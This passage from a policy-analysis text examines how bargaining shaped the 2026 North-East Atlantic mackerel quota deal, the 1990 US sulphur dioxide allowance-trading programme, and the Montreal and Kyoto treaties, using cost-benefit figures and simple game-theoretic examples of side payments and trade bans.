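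The four parties also made side payments in fish. Transfers from the other three raised Britain's share from 25.36 to 30.55 per cent, presumably in return for access to British waters. Iceland's vessels gained wider access to Norwegian and Faroese waters, as the Directorate of Fisheries' *Mackerel allocation for the 2025/2026 fishing year* (2026) confirms. The EU and Greenland were outside the deal. Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing* reports the EU fishing industry's complaint that the deal rewarded years of inflated quotas. The industry wanted the EU to respond by using its position as the main market for the other countries' fish.

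EU ministers had at first followed the advice and cut their limit by 70 per cent. AFP reports that on 30 March 2026, after failing to persuade their neighbours to do the same, they adopted the four parties' cut of 48 per cent instead. Agence Europe's *EU limits reduction in mackerel fishing quotas in 2026* says they did so without debate. The change gave Ireland's fleet another 8,000 tonnes, and RTÉ's *€32m mackerel agreement secured at EU council* puts the value of the deal at €32 million. The EU's legal duty had not bound its neighbours. While the EU alone followed the advice, its fleet gave up the extra catch and other fleets shared in any benefit to the stock.

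Russia went further and set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes. The other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which manages fishing in international waters, capped Russia's catch there at 1,495 tonnes. The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) reports that members may not refuel Russian vessels that exceed the cap or take fish from them at sea, and that the EU, Britain and Iceland can close their ports to these vessels. The measures took effect only on 28 August, though the EU had begun to enforce them in July. They penalise a country for refusing to accept its limit, which nobody had managed to do among the coastal states.

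In its next advice, in September 2026, ICES advised a catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027, twice the previous figure. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) attributes the increase to the spawning stock's recovery above the precautionary limit. Much of the increase probably reflects ICES's rules, which require much deeper cuts when a stock is below the critical level. The new figure is only 18 per cent above the 299,010 tonnes that the usual formula had given a year earlier.

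The recovery does not show that the four governments were right to exceed the advice. ICES had given the stock a 43 per cent chance of being above the critical level in 2027 even with a catch of 299,010 tonnes, so a good result was always a realistic possibility. The actual catch was higher. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) reports that the doubled advice still meant an 11 per cent cut, which implies that fleets were taking about 397,000 tonnes in 2026.

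In October 2026 all six coastal parties accepted the advised total mackerel catch for 2027, according to Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*, a Russian trade report. They did not agree on shares. The four-party deal runs through 2028 and leaves 20.55 per cent of the total for the EU, Greenland and Russia together. World Fishing reported that Mairi Gougeon, the Scottish minister responsible for fishing, had said the coastal states would fish about 107.5 per cent of the 2026 total under that deal, compared with almost 118 per cent without it. If they keep the same shares in 2027, they will catch about 379,000 tonnes, which is 26,000 more than the advised total, not counting Russia's catch.

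## The acid rain programme of 1990

In 1990 the United States Congress decided to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations and had to divide up the remaining emissions, a problem much like the one over mackerel. It fixed the total first, then let states and companies fight over the shares, and the long-term limit survived. The benefits later turned out to be very large, but Congress did not know this when it voted, and a leading economist had estimated that the costs of the law as a whole would probably exceed its benefits.

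Sulphur dioxide reacts in the air to form sulphuric acid, which falls as acid rain, sometimes hundreds of miles downwind. In America most of the gas came from coal-fired power stations. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, blame much of the problem on earlier clean-air rules. To meet local limits, power companies built more than 400 tall chimneys, which sent the gas so high that it came down in other states and Canada.

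### What ten years of research found

In 1980 Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) to run a ten-year study of the causes and effects of acid rain. Its annual budget grew from $17.4 million in 1983 to $85.6 million in 1987, according to the National Academies. The program had spent about $600 million by the end of 1990.

Reason's *No Pap* (1990) puts the cost of the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) at $500 million and says its findings contained something to upset everyone. NAPAP found that pollution from burning fossil fuels had caused most of the acidification of lakes and streams in the eastern United States, which the industry had denied. But only 4 per cent of the lakes it sampled were acidic, and it found no evidence of damage to crops. It also found no general decline of forests, although red spruce high in the eastern mountains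 was suffering. A later NAPAP report was less reassuring and listed harm to sensitive forests among the effects that research had clearly demonstrated.

Joskow and Schmalensee's *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Schmalensee helped to prepare and negotiate the government's proposal, so he had inside knowledge but was also judging his own work. They write that NAPAP had "no visible effect" on the debates of 1990. The reasons they report include NAPAP's focus on good science instead of the questions legislators had to answer, and its lack of support from environmental groups.

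In *Acid Rain*, Kulp, NAPAP's former research director, still expected the final assessment to appear during 1990, but the Senate's leaders and the administration settled their main terms in March of that year. Legislators who waited for the assessment would still not have learned how much pollution to cut. Bills in the 1980s proposed reductions of 6 to 12 million tons a year, but Schmalensee and Stavins say nobody had credible estimates of the benefits of different levels of reduction.

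NAPAP's one contribution to the law was its unusually good emissions data for 1985, which Congress used to work out how many permits each power station would get.

In 1990 the economist Paul Portney compared the costs and benefits of the bill that became the Clean Air Act Amendments. The bill also dealt with smog and toxic air pollutants, and he thought that as a whole it would probably cost more than it was worth. For the acid rain programme alone, Schmalensee and Stavins cite him as finding benefits about equal to costs. Congress passed the law despite the unfavourable estimate of the whole, but the estimate for acid rain gave it no clear reason to vote either way.

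Business groups predicted much higher costs. One of them, the Business Roundtable, expected three of the main provisions to cost as much as $104 billion a year, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Congress responded by ordering the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to carry out cost-benefit analyses of the Clean Air Act, due after the new law had passed.

### How the opponents lost their veto

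Congress had sided with the coal states in 1977, when it in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust gas, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. This protected miners of high-sulphur coal in Appalachia and the Midwest, because power companies gained less by switching to cleaner coal from the West. Older power stations remained lightly controlled, so companies kept them running. By 1985, 83 per cent of power-station emissions came from units that did not meet the 1971 standard for new units.

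During the 1980s a few people could block any change. John Dingell of Michigan chaired the House committee responsible and feared that a clean-air bill would tighten the rules for cars. Robert Byrd of West Virginia led the Senate majority for part of the decade, and his state burned and sold high-sulphur coal. President Reagan opposed new environmental regulation in general.

Some bills offered the Midwest financial compensation. A national tax on electricity would have helped pay for the clean-up, but the western and north-eastern states refused to share the cost.

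The obstacles weakened after the election of 1988. George Bush had promised to be "the Environmental President", and George Mitchell of Maine, who strongly favoured acid rain controls, replaced Byrd as majority leader. The new administration adopted a proposal from the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, to let companies trade permits to pollute. When a Senate committee approved a more expensive bill, Bush threatened to veto it, and Mitchell arranged private talks between senators and the administration.

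Byrd now asked for generous aid to miners of high-sulphur coal who would lose their jobs. The administration and the Senate leadership defeated his amendment by a single vote. Two Republicans from states without such miners voted for it, though both had among the worst environmental voting records in the Senate. Joskow and Schmalensee think the two senators probably hoped the amendment would pass because Bush had promised to veto any bill that contained it. The final law authorised a more modest $250 million for all displaced workers, and the government had spent less than $29 million of it by May 1995.

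The amendments passed the Senate by 89 votes to 11 and the House by 401 to 21.

### Who received the permits

Each permit, officially called an allowance, let its holder emit one ton of sulphur dioxide in a given year or any later one. In the first phase, from 1995 to 1999, the government issued about 5.7 million permits a year to the 261 dirtiest generating units. In the second phase, from 2000, the programme covered nearly all power stations that burned fossil fuels, with a long-term cap of 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what they had emitted in 1980. Companies could buy and sell permits but had to monitor their emissions continuously. The fine for each ton emitted without a permit was $2,000.

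The government gave away almost all the permits, which Congress expected to be worth about $5 billion a year once the second phase began. A formula set the starting allocation by multiplying a unit's past fuel use by a standard emission rate. Negotiators then added exceptions, and the rules for the second phase grew to about 30 provisions.

Many of these provisions had an obvious beneficiary. One required a state to have a large generating capacity and population growth of more than 25 per cent between 1980 and 1988, conditions which only Florida met. Another helped a utility with fewer than 78,000 customers, in Springfield, Missouri. The chairman of the Senate environment committee obtained extra permits for power stations in his own state, North Dakota. Two generating units in Wisconsin received permits although they had shut down in 1988.

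Joskow and Schmalensee compared the permits each state received with the number it would have received under simpler rules. The table shows the differences in permits per year, rounded to the nearest thousand.

| State | First phase, compared with the formula | First phase, extra permits for scrubbers | Second phase, compared with simpler rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ohio | +58,000 | 167,000 | little change |
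| Indiana | +47,000 | 104,000 | −15,000 |
| Illinois | +25,000 | 0 | +57,000 |
| Tennessee | −17,000 | 111,000 | −50,000 |
| Kentucky | −13,000 | 83,000 | −31,000 |
| West Virginia | −21,000 | 96,000 | −94,000 |
| Pennsylvania | −26,000 | 76,000 | −88,000 |
| Georgia | −26,000 | 0 | −11,000 |
| New York | −3,000 | 12,000 | +59,000 |
| California | no units covered | – | +62,000 |

Ohio, Indiana and Illinois shared a bonus of 200,000 permits a year in the first phase. Midwestern politicians had demanded some form of cost-sharing, and Indiana and Illinois held senior positions on the House subcommittees that dealt with the bill. At $200 each, a price Joskow and Schmalensee use, the bonus was worth $40 million a year.

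Coal interests obtained a separate pool of 3.5 million permits for companies that installed scrubbers. A power station with a scrubber can keep burning high-sulphur coal, so these permits helped keep miners in work. Joskow and Schmalensee suspect that West Virginia and Pennsylvania concentrated on scrubbers and aid for miners and neglected the ordinary permits. Illinois does not fit this explanation, since it mined a lot of high-sulphur coal and still did well in both phases.

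The second phase was worth much more, and the dirtiest states generally did worse in it than they would have under the simpler rules. Large states with close elections did better, as did states with senior members on the House energy committee, though even Dingell's Michigan came out behind. Measures of dirtiness and political influence explained less than half of the differences between states.

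Much of the compensation went to states whose votes could help pass the law, whereas under the Kaldor-Hicks test it would have gone to the states that lost most. Once West Virginia could no longer stop the bill, its supporters had little reason to compensate the state fully. Joskow and Schmalensee tested this by assuming that every member of Congress would vote for whichever rule gave their state more permits. An equal percentage cut for every state, which would have given high-emitting states more permits, would have lost to the basic formula by 70 votes to 24 in the Senate and 303 to 126 in the House.

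### Why the shares hardly affected the total

Suppose two power stations, X and Y, each emit 10 tons, and the government issues only 10 one-ton permits. X can cut its emissions for $200 a ton and Y for $600. If permits trade at $400, X will cut all 10 tons and sell Y any permits it received, however the government divided them at first.

| Permits given to X and Y | X's gain or loss | Y's gain or loss | Together | Tons emitted |
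| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 5 | 0 | −$2,000 | −$2,000 | 10 |
| 8 and 2 | +$1,200 | −$3,200 | −$2,000 | 10 |
| 2 and 8 | −$1,200 | −$800 | −$2,000 | 10 |

This is Coase's argument about the cattle-raiser and the farmer, applied to a market that Congress created. Politicians can move thousands of dollars from one company to another without increasing pollution or the cost of cutting it. If trading is difficult, that cost can rise, because the company that can cut pollution most cheaply may not be the one that does. Joskow and Schmalensee estimated that, without trading between states, an equal percentage cut would have cost about 30 per cent more than the cheapest distribution, while the actual distribution would have cost 5 to 10 per cent more.

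Trading keeps total emissions fixed only if politicians cannot issue more permits. Early in the talks, the Senate negotiators agreed on a rule they called the ratchet. If the second-phase allocations added up to more than the limit, almost all of them would be scaled down in proportion. A senator who won extra permits for one state therefore took them from all the others. An EU fisheries minister, by contrast, gains by getting the catch limit raised for everyone.

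Most people involved expected the ratchet, which scaled allocations down to fit the limit, to cut them by less than 5 per cent. When EPA calculated the cut in 1992, it came to almost 10 per cent, because the permits Congress had promised exceeded the limit by about that much.

Bargaining did loosen the limit somewhat. A last-minute bonus for Ohio, Indiana and Illinois fell outside the ratchet and allowed about a million extra tons over five years. The permits for scrubbers cancelled out the reduction that the Senate had gained by starting the programme in 1995 instead of 1996. Other bonuses raised the limit to about 9.4 million tons a year until 2009. These concessions were all temporary, and the long-term cap of 8.95 million tons stayed in place.

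Giving away the permits still cost the public money, because the government could have auctioned them and used the revenue to reduce taxes. Schmalensee and Stavins say nobody argued for this at the time, and power companies would have fought it. Giving away permits was politically easier than the electricity tax had been, partly because no taxpayer received a bill.

A national cap also doesn't control where the pollution falls. A company could in principle buy enough permits to keep polluting heavily upwind of a city. Schmalensee and Stavins report that no serious local concentrations of pollution resulted, though one study they cite found that the programme would have done more good if each permit had allowed fewer emissions where they did more harm.

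### The benefit that early studies barely counted

Emissions from power stations fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while the stations generated a quarter more electricity from coal. Emissions reached the long-term target in 2007. Schmalensee and Stavins put the programme's annual benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion and its annual costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion, so even the lowest estimate of benefits is about thirty times the highest estimate of costs. They describe the health benefits alone as more than fifty times the costs.

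More than 95 per cent of this gain comes from human health, and very little from lakes and forests. Sulphur dioxide forms sulphate particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, which people inhale, and evidence that such particles kill people accumulated rapidly in the decade after 1990. *A fresh look at the benefits and costs of the US acid rain program* (Chestnut and Mills, 2005) compared new estimates with those made in 1990 and found that health had become much more prominent. Acidified ecosystems recover much more slowly than scientists had expected, and Schmalensee and Stavins think the ecological benefits were probably smaller than the programme's costs, though at least one study disagrees.

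EPA's studies of the amendments as a whole also found that benefits exceed costs. The agency first forecast benefits of about $110 billion and costs of about $27 billion for 2010, according to edie's *Benefits of clean air amendments outweigh costs by four to one*. EPA's *The Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act from 1990 to 2020* (2015) gives about $2 trillion in benefits and $65 billion in costs for 2020. About 85 per cent of those benefits come from preventing 230,000 early deaths from particles, or roughly $7.4 million per death. These totals include the rules on smog and toxic pollutants, so they do not measure the acid rain programme alone.

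Costs were also lower than forecast. Trading cost 15 to 90 per cent less than various conventional regulations that Congress might have chosen. But the programme was also lucky that Congress had deregulated the railways between 1976 and 1980, which made it much cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power stations in the Midwest. That reform accounts for about a third of the emission cuts in the programme's first years.

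### How far to trust the estimates

The programme's large estimated benefit depends on the assumption that pollution is the reason people in polluted places die younger. EPA (2015) made the same assumption when it estimated that the Clean Air Act produced benefits of between $5.6 trillion and $49.4 trillion from 1970 to 1990, at a direct cost of $523 billion. That range does not account for the possibility that the assumption is wrong. If it were wrong, the acid rain programme would lose nearly all its estimated benefits, and the rest would be worth a few billion dollars a year at most. Errors in the dollar value placed on a life matter much less, because the programme's benefits would still far exceed its costs even if that value were ten times too high.

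Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act*, found that researchers had identified new kinds of benefit after the rules took effect, but they wrote that comparing all the benefits and costs of the Act is "beyond present capabilities". The evidence that the acid rain programme was worthwhile is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio of benefits to costs.

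An analyst in 1990 could not have known how many people the particles killed. But Kulp's article lists human health among the effects that scientists already suspected when NAPAP began. Leaving a suspected benefit out of the sum values it at zero. Suppose a measure costs 4, has known benefits of 4, and has a one-in-ten chance of also preventing harm worth 50. Its expected net benefit is 5, but counting only the certain benefits gives 0.

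A more useful study would have calculated how large the uncertain benefit had to be for the programme to break even. If a programme's known costs exceed its known benefits by $1 billion a year, and each early death prevented is valued at $7.4 million, it needs to prevent about 135 deaths a year to break even. Scientists could have discussed whether that number was plausible long before they could estimate the true one. The same calculation is possible for uncertain catastrophe risk, though there is less evidence to judge the result against.

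Congress may simply have been lucky when it overrode the cost-benefit findings on acid rain, in which case the programme proves little. Congress acted to protect lakes and forests, and the programme helped them less than it had hoped. This does not show that legislators judged the health effects better than Portney did. Supporters of any bad project can also claim that it has uncounted benefits. For Swedish roads and the Turin–Lyon railway, most of the known errors made the projects look better than they were, because costs were higher than the analysts had estimated.

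This reply is right about the size of the benefits but less convincing about the low costs and the stable cap. Economists had predicted that trading would save money, and the negotiators adopted the ratchet to stop special favours from raising the total. Those parts of the success came from the design of the bargain and could be repeated elsewhere.

The same design made it hard to correct the cap. If the later health estimates are even roughly right, a much lower cap would have been worth its cost, but Congress had not given EPA the power to change the number of permits in response to new evidence. In 2005 EPA tried to tighten the cap indirectly by making power stations in many eastern states surrender three permits for each ton they emitted. The price of a permit rose above $1,200 that year. In 2008 a federal court ruled that EPA lacked the authority, and the replacement rules set separate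 limits for each state and restricted trade between them. Companies then had almost no use for the national permits, which sold for 56 cents at the 2012 auction.

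## The ozone and climate treaties

Congress voted on acid rain before anyone had properly counted the deaths that cleaner air would prevent. Three years earlier, officials deciding what the United States should demand in talks on the ozone layer already had an estimate of the lives at stake, and it helped win over a government that disliked regulation. In 1997 the United States helped negotiate a climate treaty that it never ratified. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes both decisions to each treaty's expected costs and benefits for the United States.

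The ozone layer shields the earth from some of the sun's radiation. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, rise through the atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Researchers had estimated in 1971 that losing 1 per cent of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. American shoppers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in all but essential sprays, at little cost.

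European governments did much less. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest CFC producers.

### The dispute in the Reagan administration

From 1983 the United States asked other countries to copy its ban on CFCs in sprays, which would have cost Americans almost nothing. By the end of 1986 the talks had turned to cutting CFCs in general, which divided the administration. EPA wanted deep cuts, the Office of Management and Budget (the White House's budget office) was sceptical, and some officials agreed with industry that a freeze was enough. In 1987 the Senate voted 80–2 to ask President Reagan to seek an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least half and the virtual elimination of these chemicals.

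The president's Council of Economic Advisers then compared the costs and benefits of controls. Like EPA, it expected that without controls ozone loss would cause more than five million additional deaths from skin cancer by 2165. It found that preventing these deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, whether it used EPA's cost estimate or industry's, so sceptics could no longer win the argument by disputing EPA's figures. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, called the study a major break. *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (DeCanio, 2003) also concludes that economic arguments played a significant role in the US decision to lead the international effort.

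The study seems to have influenced the administration, which settled its position after reading it, but the sceptics were already losing by then. The Senate had voted, British scientists had discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and DuPont, the largest American producer, had accepted a freeze. One analyst quoted by Sunstein thought that even a rough comparison of costs and benefits, without numbers, would have been enough.

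The United States proposed a 95 per cent cut in CFCs, and the European Community wanted a freeze. In September 1987 they met roughly halfway in the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. Bargaining thus weakened the first version of the treaty, but in 1990 the members agreed to phase out several CFCs completely.

### The balances for the United States and the world

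*Of Montreal and Kyoto* compares EPA's figures for the Montreal Protocol with figures for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Sunstein compiled the Kyoto figures from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Treaty, and whose balance | Benefits ($ billion) | Costs ($ billion) | Net ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal, United States | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
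| Montreal, United States if it acted alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Montreal, world, 1987–2060 | about 1,130 | 235 | about +900 |
| Kyoto, United States | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto, United States if it acted alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |
| Kyoto, world | 96 | 217 | about −120 |

The American figures for Montreal are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures are in 1990 dollars. Montreal's estimated gain is smaller for the world than for the United States only because the estimates cover different periods. The EPA counted deaths up to 2165, whereas the world total, based on a Canadian study, stops in 2060.

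EPA estimated that the United States would gain $65 for every dollar it spent protecting the ozone layer, even if no other country acted. EPA may have wanted the treaty to look good, but even if it had overstated the benefits sixtyfold, they would still have exceeded the costs. The agency also used a fairly low discount rate. A higher one would have shrunk the benefits, though probably not by a factor of 60.

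For the United States, acting alone would still have been a poor substitute for a treaty. EPA expected the world to lose half its ozone by 2100 without controls, and 49 per cent if only the United States acted, because other countries' emissions would keep growing. With the treaty, it expected a loss of 1.2 per cent. Other countries' participation was therefore worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States, which gave it good reason to help pay for that participation.

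The Kyoto Protocol required rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level, on average, by 2008–12. The American target was 7 per cent below, and developing countries had no targets. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimate of the American cost depended mainly on how freely countries could trade emission permits. It was $852 billion without effective trading, $325 billion if rich countries traded among themselves, and $91 billion if the whole world traded, which was still more than seven times the benefit.

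Nordhaus and Boyer calculated that the treaty would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, so the benefit was small. They also expected gradual warming to harm the United States much less than India or Africa.

The world's loss is smaller than America's because much of the American cost is money paid for other countries' permits. Russia's target let it emit as much as in 1990, although its economic collapse had already cut its emissions to 70 per cent of that level, and it could sell the difference. Sunstein wonders whether such revenue should count as a benefit, and also gives a loss of $242 billion that excludes it. But permit payments are transfers, like the fuel duty on the trucks between Turin and Lyon, so the smaller loss, which counts the revenue, is the right one to use.

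Sunstein thinks senators needed only a rough sense of the consequences, and that formal and informal assessments supported the same conclusion. He does not claim that the senators had read any of these figures.

### How the producers changed sides

In the 1970s a DuPont executive told senators that the theory that chlorine depletes ozone was purely speculative. In 1986 the company supported an international freeze on CFCs, and it later promised to stop making them. Sunstein says the reasons for this change remain unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable and had become bad publicity. DuPont had also made progress with substitutes, in which American companies probably had an advantage over foreign ones. European officials suspected that American producers had already developed substitutes in secret.

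A ban on the old product would create a market for the new one, but only if most countries joined. DuPont warned that otherwise production would move to countries outside the treaty. The companies best placed to block the agreement therefore came to need as many countries as possible to join it.

This explains Britain's behaviour better than a national cost-benefit balance does. British skin was as vulnerable as American skin, yet the government resisted controls for as long as ICI did. By 1990 ICI had recognised the commercial opportunity in substitutes, and the European Community was pressing for a complete phase-out. Nobody had to pay the producers to accept controls, because the treaty itself created new business for them, a prospect that the American coal miners in the previous section did not have.

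### How a trade ban makes joining worthwhile

The economist Scott Barrett gives more of the credit to the treaty's design. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argues that an environmental treaty has to attract members, make them comply and still require large changes. Achieving one or two of these is easy. For example, a treaty that requires no changes can have full membership and perfect compliance.

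The Montreal Protocol bans its members from trading CFCs, or products that contain them, with non-members. Its members also created a fund, which began with about $400 million and pays the extra cost to poorer countries of switching to other chemicals.

An invented example helps show the effect of the ban. Suppose ten identical countries use CFCs. Phasing them out costs a country 3 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself. If all ten do so, each gains 10 at a cost of 3, for a net gain of 7. But a country that stays out saves 3 and loses only 1, whatever the others do. Each country is therefore better off staying out, so none of them phases out CFCs.

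Now suppose members refuse to trade in these goods with outsiders, and trade with each partner is worth 0.5 to a country. A country's best choice then depends on how many of the other nine have joined.

If no other country has joined the treaty, a country that joins loses trade with all nine others, worth 4.5, on top of the net cost of 2, so it stays out. If five have joined, it loses 2.5 in trade by staying out and 2 by joining. Joining saves only 0.5 in trade, which is less than the net cost, so it still stays out. If seven have joined, it loses 3.5 by staying out and 1 by joining. Joining now saves 2.5, which is more than the net cost, so it joins. The last two countries then have even more reason to join, and they do.

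A payment from the fund lowers the number of members needed to start this process. The table shows how much a country gains or loses by joining instead of staying out.

| Other countries already in | No trade ban | Trade ban | Trade ban and a payment of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −2 | −6.5 | −4.5 |
| 4 | −2 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −2 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 7 | −2 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| 9 | −2 | +2.5 | +4.5 |

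The trade ban works only if outsiders believe members will impose it, even though members would lose trade too. Barrett argues that members had their own reason to carry out the threat. If they kept trading with an outsider, factories could move there and undo the members' cuts, which economists call leakage. In the example, if a member gains 0.5 from trading with an outsider but loses 0.6 from the resulting leakage, it is better off with the ban. The members never had to impose the ban to make countries join.

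The threat is easier to observe in a dispute at the World Trade Organization, which enforces trade rules. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the organisation ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, which had decided the previous presidential election. President George W. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

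A trade ban without a fund can force a country into a treaty that leaves it worse off. Suppose one of the ten gains only 0.1 from each country's phase-out instead of 1. If everyone joins, it gains 1 and pays 3, a net loss of 2. It still joins if the other nine have, because staying out would mean gaining 0.9 and losing 4.5 in trade, a net loss of 3.6. It is in the same position as the country that accepted a road it didn't want because its neighbour controlled its port. A payment of 3 from a fund would leave it 1 better off than with no treaty.

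Some poorer countries were in this position. Skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens people with light skin, and India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced over 90 per cent of its CFCs. The treaty gave developing countries a ten-year delay as well as money. According to Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), also by Barrett, combining payments with a trade ban mattered because the payments made the agreement fair, so the ban could enforce it without seeming illegitimate.

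The evidence for the ban's effect is indirect, since nobody can observe how many countries would have joined without it. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries which liberalised trade tended to ratify amendments to the Montreal Protocol faster, as Barrett's account predicts. But governments that open their markets may also be more willing to sign treaties in general. Many countries also cut CFCs sooner and by more than the treaty required, which counts against Barrett's account. Sunstein takes this as a sign that they were following their own interests, but he accepts that the prospect of the treaty may have encouraged them.

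The two explanations are more compatible than they seem. In the example, nobody wants to join first. Sunstein's figures show why the United States was willing to, and the trade ban and fund that Barrett describes show why countries with much less to gain joined later.

### The Senate and Kyoto

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Chuck Hagel and Robert Byrd, who defended West Virginia's coal miners. In it, senators asked President Clinton not to sign any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set limits for rich countries without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. Ratifying a treaty takes 67 votes in the Senate, so the Kyoto Protocol had no realistic chance of ratification even before negotiators finished writing it.

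Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but promised not to ask for ratification until developing countries participated meaningfully. Bush rejected it in 2001 because it exempted 80 per cent of the world and would, he said, seriously harm the American economy.

The resolution supports Sunstein in one respect, since senators evidently cared much less about equal timing when a treaty was cheap. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, so it would have failed the Senate's condition about them, but the Senate had approved it unanimously in 1988.

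But formal analysis did not drive the senators' decision. Nordhaus and Boyer published their estimates in 2000, three years after the vote. Estimates from around the time of the treaty varied so widely that each side could quote one. An early study by the Clinton administration estimated that the treaty would add $70–110 a year to the average family's energy bill. The Department of Energy expected electricity prices to rise by 20 to 86 per cent. An industry-funded study predicted a cost of $2,700 per household and the loss of 2.4 million jobs. Sunstein considers the industry study's figures wildly inflated but says they received a great deal of publicity. On ozone, by contrast, the conclusion had been the same whether one used industry's cost estimates or EPA's.

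Another weakness in Sunstein's argument is that the national and global balances of costs and benefits agree for each treaty. By his figures, Montreal is good for both the United States and the world, and Kyoto is bad for both. He admits that a government that cared about everybody equally would have made the same two choices. His main answer is that the officials involved were looking at domestic costs and benefits.

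Barrett (1998) estimated in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* that Kyoto's total benefits should exceed its costs if countries made the cuts as cheaply as possible. If he was right, the treaty could have been worthwhile for the world and still a loss for the United States. The American refusal would then be much stronger evidence that countries decide based on their own costs and benefits.

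The countries that gained could in principle have compensated the United States. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates of the damage from 2.5°C of warming show why nobody proposed such compensation.

| Country or region | Loss as share of GDP |
| --- | --- |
| India | 4.93% |
| Africa | 3.91% |
| Western Europe | 2.83% |
| United States | 0.45% |
| China | 0.22% |
| Russia | −0.65% (a gain) |

Much of the payment would have had to come from India and Africa and go to the United States, the richest country in the world and the one that had emitted the most. An article published by the Cato Institute discusses whether America's wealth and past emissions instead oblige it to sign a treaty that is best for the world but not for itself. The Kaldor-Hicks test cannot settle that question, because it ignores who caused the harm and who can afford to pay.

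The Kyoto Protocol included one large side payment, the spare emissions permits it gave Russia. But those permits rewarded Russia for a fall in emissions that had already happened, whereas the Montreal Protocol's fund paid for countries to replace chemicals they were still using.

Kyoto also had no effective way to enforce its targets. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could refuse to join that period unless the others gave it an easier target. By 2005 emissions were above their 1990 levels by 25 per cent in Canada, which had promised a 6 per cent cut, by 25 per cent in New Zealand and by 53 per cent in Spain. They were up by 16 per cent in the United States, which never ratified the treaty. Ratification had made little visible difference by then, and where emissions had fallen, they had done so for other reasons.

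Adding a trade ban to the climate treaty would not have been a simple remedy. Customs officers can identify a can of CFCs or a refrigerator that contains them, but they cannot tell from a steel beam how much its production emitted, which depends partly on where the factory got its electricity. A large share of a country's emissions also comes from homes, cars and power stations that export nothing. Barrett warns that countries are less likely to believe threats of severe sanctions, and that sanctions in support of a treaty that others consider unfair could start a trade war. His case for the Montreal design therefore depends partly on the properties of CFCs, and he acknowledges that the starting conditions for protecting the ozone layer were unusually favourable. A similar ban in a treaty on frontier AI would need to cover goods that are as easy to identify.

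### What higher damage estimates change

Estimates of climate damage rose after the American decision. In 2006 the Stern Review, a study for the British government, put the total loss from unchecked warming at 5 to 20 per cent of world output. Many earlier estimates were around 1 or 2 per cent for rich countries and 5 per cent or more for poor ones.

If Kyoto's benefits rise in proportion to climate damage, damage would have to be 2.3 times what Nordhaus and Boyer assumed for the treaty to break even for the world. For the United States, it would have to be 27 times as high, or nearly 8 times with worldwide permit trading. The Stern Review's range of estimates makes the global figure plausible. But its pessimistic case for the United States was a loss of 1.2 per cent of output at 3°C of warming, less than three times Nordhaus and Boyer's figure for 2.5°C, although that estimate did not fully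 count hurricanes and other extreme weather.

Higher estimates could therefore make Kyoto a good treaty for the world while leaving it a bad one for the United States. They widen the gap between the world's net benefit and that of the United States, which makes agreement more valuable without making the United States more likely to sign.

A catastrophe would affect the American balance more, since Nordhaus and Boyer put the loss from catastrophic warming at 22 per cent of American output, almost 50 times the loss from gradual warming. But a treaty that lowers the temperature by 0.03°C would hardly prevent one. Kyoto's supporters could reasonably reply that it was a first step whose value lay in the treaties to follow. This possibility is the most important omission from Sunstein's figures, though a treaty that members could ignore was a weak foundation for stricter ones.

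Physics Today's *Does Reagan’s cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012) quotes Sunstein's later view that the benefits of a sensible climate agreement would greatly outweigh the costs, and he has never argued that climate treaties are a bad bargain in general. As with the airport at Foulness, a good reason to reject one proposal did not justify abandoning the search for a better one, yet for years the American government did little except collect information and encourage research.

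### Which findings survive bargaining

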